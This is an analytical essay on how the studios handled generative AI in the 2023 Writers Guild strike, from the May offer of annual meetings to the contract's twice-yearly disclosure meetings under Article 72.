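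Guild members had already authorised a strike, with 97.85 percent in favour. On May 1 the negotiating committee unanimously rejected the studios' last offer, and the strike began just after midnight. In a letter to members that day, the guild accused the companies of turning writing into freelance work (WGA, 2023). The letter's complaints began with the companies' refusal to guarantee any weekly employment in episodic television and ended with their "stonewalling" on free work for screenwriters and on AI.

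### The May 1 chart

The Guild also published its two-page chart of proposals and offers that day. In the studios' column, the row on AI reads: "Rejected our proposal. Countered by offering annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology."

According to the Writers Guild of America chart, the studios "refused to make a counter" of any kind on seven other proposals. These included a minimum number of writers for each television series, a minimum number of weeks of work, and a residual that would rise with a programme's audience. Read without them, the AI row makes AI look like the subject on which the studios were least willing to move.

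The studios offered meetings in response to only one other demand. Screenwriters often do free rewrites before a studio will pay for a finished draft, so the Guild wanted a guaranteed second paid step for anyone earning less than 250 percent of the minimum. The studios offered to hold meetings to educate their executives and producers about free work. They seem to have offered meetings when they were willing to listen to a complaint but not to change the contract over it.

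The Guild estimated that its proposals would gain writers about $429 million a year and that the studios' offer was worth about $86 million. The chart doesn't break down either total by proposal. AI probably made up very little of the $343 million gap, because the Guild sought no new payment for it.

### Why the studios refused

August and Iwinski gave much the same reason for the refusal. Iwinski said the studios did not want to rule out something they might take advantage of later. August called the studios' position "ominous and unacceptable."

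The refusal added to the alarm of the guild's negotiators, because a studio that did not intend to use AI drafts to cut writers' pay would have lost little by promising not to. But company negotiators tend to avoid giving up options whether or not they plan to use them, so the refusal was only weak evidence of a plan.

The AMPTP said publicly on May 4 that AI needed much more discussion, "which we've committed to doing." The annual meetings are the only commitment to discuss AI on record from that time. *Navigating Guild and Union AI Positions* (2026), a review by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, says the studios considered bargaining premature because they did not necessarily know how they intended to use AI. According to Coyle, they preferred to wait until 2026.

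These explanations are compatible. Companies that don't know how they will use a technology have a reason to avoid limits on it, and it is hard to write good rules for unknown uses. But a delay would have favored the studios, which could have experimented freely until 2026 while the contract's ban on strikes left writers with little power to object to the results.

### What annual meetings would have required

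The chart gives only the outline of the offer. In the May 5 Associated Press article *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike*, Coyle (2023) described the meetings as a chance to go over definitions in a fast-changing field. On either description, the studios would have had to attend and talk, but not to disclose their own use of AI, bargain over it or hold off until the Guild had responded.

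Suppose a studio had started generating first drafts with AI in the autumn of 2023 and paying writers the rewrite minimum to fix them. The Guild could have asked about this at the next annual meeting, and the studio could have declined to discuss its plans. Even if the studio had answered fully, the writers would still have received the lower fee.

The meetings might have helped the Guild prepare for the 2026 talks by teaching it more about the technology. But by then it might also have faced established practices. Chris Keyser, who co-chaired the negotiating committee, told Scriptnotes that when a provision has stood for several rounds, the AMPTP calls it mature and resists changing it. Keyser was talking about streaming, where the Guild had lost a round of bargaining to the pandemic, and the committee understandably didn't want to repeat that experience with AI.

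### The first week of the strike

Writers ridiculed the offer at once. Lowell Peterson, the executive director of WGA East, told Hyperallergic on May 3 that its wording meant nothing, adding, "Maybe AI generated that." Eric Heisserer, who wrote the Netflix film *Bird Box* and sat on the negotiating committee, joked that it was nice of the studios to offer a meeting about how they were exploiting AI against writers. *Hollywood strikes inflamed by claim AI could do writers’ jobs* (2023), an Agence France-Presse story in Dawn, included his joke and reported that the studios' refusal had fuelled anger and fear on the picket lines.

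Few of the writers interviewed for that report believed that a computer could do their work, but they were insulted that the studios seemed to believe it. Remarks at a conference in Beverly Hills the same week made this worse. The producer Todd Lieberman predicted that AI would write a good film within three years, and Rob Wade, the chief executive of Fox's entertainment division, expected AI to be able to handle scripts, editing and storyboards within about ten. Neither man was speaking for the AMPTP in the talks, but writers who had just read the chart had some reason to connect it with these predictions.

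Some of the anger at the chart was about issues other than AI. Karen Joseph Adcock, a writer on *The Bear*, called the document "incredibly offensive" in *Technology*, an article from Loyola Marymount University. The article then turns directly to the AI dispute, but the complaints Adcock listed were short jobs, barriers to promotion, shrinking residuals and the studios' refusal to support having writers on set.

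The picket signs were similarly mixed. Coyle saw signs that read "ChatGPT doesn't have childhood trauma" and "I heard AI refuses to take notes." Hyperallergic's article was about AI, but none of the slogans it quoted from the first two days mentioned AI. One was "Don't Uber Writing," a reference to gig work, and another threatened to spoil the ending of *Succession* unless writers were paid.

Reporters often opened with AI and then explained that it was secondary. Coyle called chatbots one of the leading reasons for the walkout but described the action as a strike for better pay. In *Time*, Shah (2023) wrote in *The Writers Strike Is Taking a Stand on AI* that AI was just one aspect of the dispute and that the Guild's top priorities were compensation and residuals. *'Plagiarism machines'* (2023), a Reuters article in The Hindu, called AI one of several issues.

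### How AI came to stand for the strike

AI became a more prominent issue over the summer. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike on July 14 with its own AI demands, mainly about digital copies of performers. Ten days later, Dalton (2023) wrote in the Associated Press article *Writers strike* that AI had "surged to the forefront" of Hollywood's labour fights. By the end of September, Coyle judged that no issue had resonated more during the walkout, and that "a seemingly lesser demand" had become "an existential rallying cry."

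This is a reporter's impression, since Coyle cited no polling or count of news coverage, but the earlier articles are consistent with it. The explanation is convincing, because residuals and minimum staffing are hard to explain on a picket sign, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT and imagine what it might do to their own job.

Some later accounts, including Goethe-Institut's *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood*, say the Guild's leaders presented the dispute as a Hollywood story of man versus machine. August gave many interviews about AI, but the Guild put AI last in its strike letter, and its president, Meredith Stiehm, did not mention it in her first weekly update. She celebrated the funny signs and massive news coverage and warned members about the gig economy (WGA, 2023). Picketers and journalists probably did as much as the leadership to make AI the symbol of the strike.

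### Was AI a cause of the strike?

Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* gives AI as the reason for the strike in its title. The Guild made a quite different case to its members before the talks, part of which Keyser read aloud on Scriptnotes in October 2023. Drawing on a survey answered by almost 7,000 members, the Guild blamed the shift to streaming for devaluing writers' work and cited poor residuals, free rewrites, short seasons and small writers' rooms. The passages Keyser read do not mention AI. Keyser also said that the leadership had realised early on that it could not reduce the campaign to one or two issues.

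AI was one of many subjects on which the studios gave ground in the contract that ended the strike. A second Writers Guild of America chart, dated September 25, compares the final terms with the positions of May 1. Of the seven proposals that the studios had refused to counter, six produced some gain for writers, including minimum staffing and a bonus for widely watched streaming programmes. The exception was a minimum weekly rate during post-production. The Guild valued the whole deal at $233 million a year, about 43 percent of the way from the studios' May offer to the Guild's May demands.

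AI still mattered to the decision to strike. In April 2026, TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* recalled that the Guild had named the refusal to discuss AI protections as a major reason for the pickets. But with a fivefold gap on money and no counter-offer on staffing, writers would probably have walked out even if the two sides had agreed on AI.

### The studios' August offers

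The two sides' chief negotiators met on August 4, the 95th day of the strike, for the first time since it began. According to the Guild's letter to members, which The Ankler's *WGA* published in full, the AMPTP's president, Carol Lombardini, was now willing to talk about AI and to improve a few television minimums, but still would not discuss minimum staffing or residuals based on success.

AI may have been one of the easier subjects for the studios to concede, because a promise to pay full rates for work on AI drafts costs nothing unless a studio uses them. The AMPTP had also already made the actors a detailed proposal on consent and payment for AI. In Loeb & Loeb's *Why Studios Don’t Think AI Is an Obstacle to Ending the Strikes* (2023), the labour lawyer Ivy Kagan Bierman cited that proposal when she said it would not be surprising if the writers soon got more than an annual meeting.

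On August 11, the AMPTP offered a 69-page package that accepted that AI text was not literary material and could not reduce a writer's pay, credit or separated rights. The package also required disclosure of AI text and banned making writers use AI to write. AMPTP (2023) complained that writers given AI text would be better protected than writers given a script by a British writer working outside the MBA. That is true, and the Guild had been asking for this exception since March.

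The Guild gave the studios details of its revised AI proposal on August 16, and the AMPTP replied with a new version the next day. On August 22, four chief executives met the Guild's negotiators. Twenty minutes after the meeting ended, the AMPTP published the August 11 terms. The Guild saw this as an attempt to bypass its leaders and appeal to members directly.

In WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), the negotiating committee acknowledged "real discussions" and movement on AI, but objected that the companies still would not regulate the use of writers' work to train AI to write new film and television content. That objection is narrower than the ban on all training in the May chart, so the Guild may already have scaled back its demand. The AMPTP maintained that the two sides were close on AI and that the Guild had not responded when asked to identify any remaining holes in the offer,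 although the August 24 letter identified at least one, the use of writers' work for training.

| | Offer of May 1 | Offer of August 11, as the AMPTP described it | Contract of September 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text can't reduce pay, credit or separated rights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company must disclose AI text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company can't make writers use AI to write | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on training | No | No | No, but both sides reserve their rights |
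| Meetings | Annual | Not mentioned | At least twice a year, if the Guild asks |

After 102 days of the 148-day strike, the studios had therefore conceded most of the final rules on AI text. Most of the remaining disputes concerned other subjects, such as staffing, where the AMPTP called the Guild "entrenched." But AI was also among the last issues settled. Coyle reported that the wording of the AI terms helped prolong the talks in their final week, partly because the technology was changing so fast.

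The strike ended on September 27 after 148 days, and members ratified the contract in October.

### Meetings twice a year

A stronger version of the rejected offer became paragraph G of Article 72. The WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023) requires each company to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss and review information about the company's "use and intended use" of generative AI in developing and producing films and programmes.

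In May the studios had offered to discuss advances in technology, which they could have done with a presentation about other companies' products. Paragraph G covers what each company itself is doing and plans to do. It also binds each company separately. If the Guild requested every meeting it is entitled to with just the eight companies named in its strike letter, it would hold at least sixteen a year. It is unclear from the May chart whether the studios would have met the Guild separately or together.

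Paragraph G also preserves the Guild's right under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce Article 72. If the Guild suspected that a studio had passed off an AI draft as a person's work, it could ask for records and bring a claim under the article's other rules. Under the May offer, it would have had no AI terms to enforce.

The strike may not be the only reason for the more frequent meetings. The directors' union had also won twice-yearly meetings about AI, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, and it had settled without striking. Lombardini told the Guild on August 4 that the directors' deal would be the model on any issue the unions shared.

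Paragraph G requires a company to discuss its plans, but not to change them or get the Guild's agreement. The meetings are subject to "appropriate confidentiality agreements," so the Guild may learn things it can't tell its members.

Little is public about what has happened at the meetings. The Guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the Guild had met individually with every major studio, as the contract provides, and had seen no evidence that these studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on such material. This is somewhat reassuring, particularly because the union has every reason to publicise a violation. But the Guild depends on what studios choose to disclose and what writers notice, and the statement covers only the major studios. Loeb & Loeb note that the right to the meetings continues under the 2026 contract.
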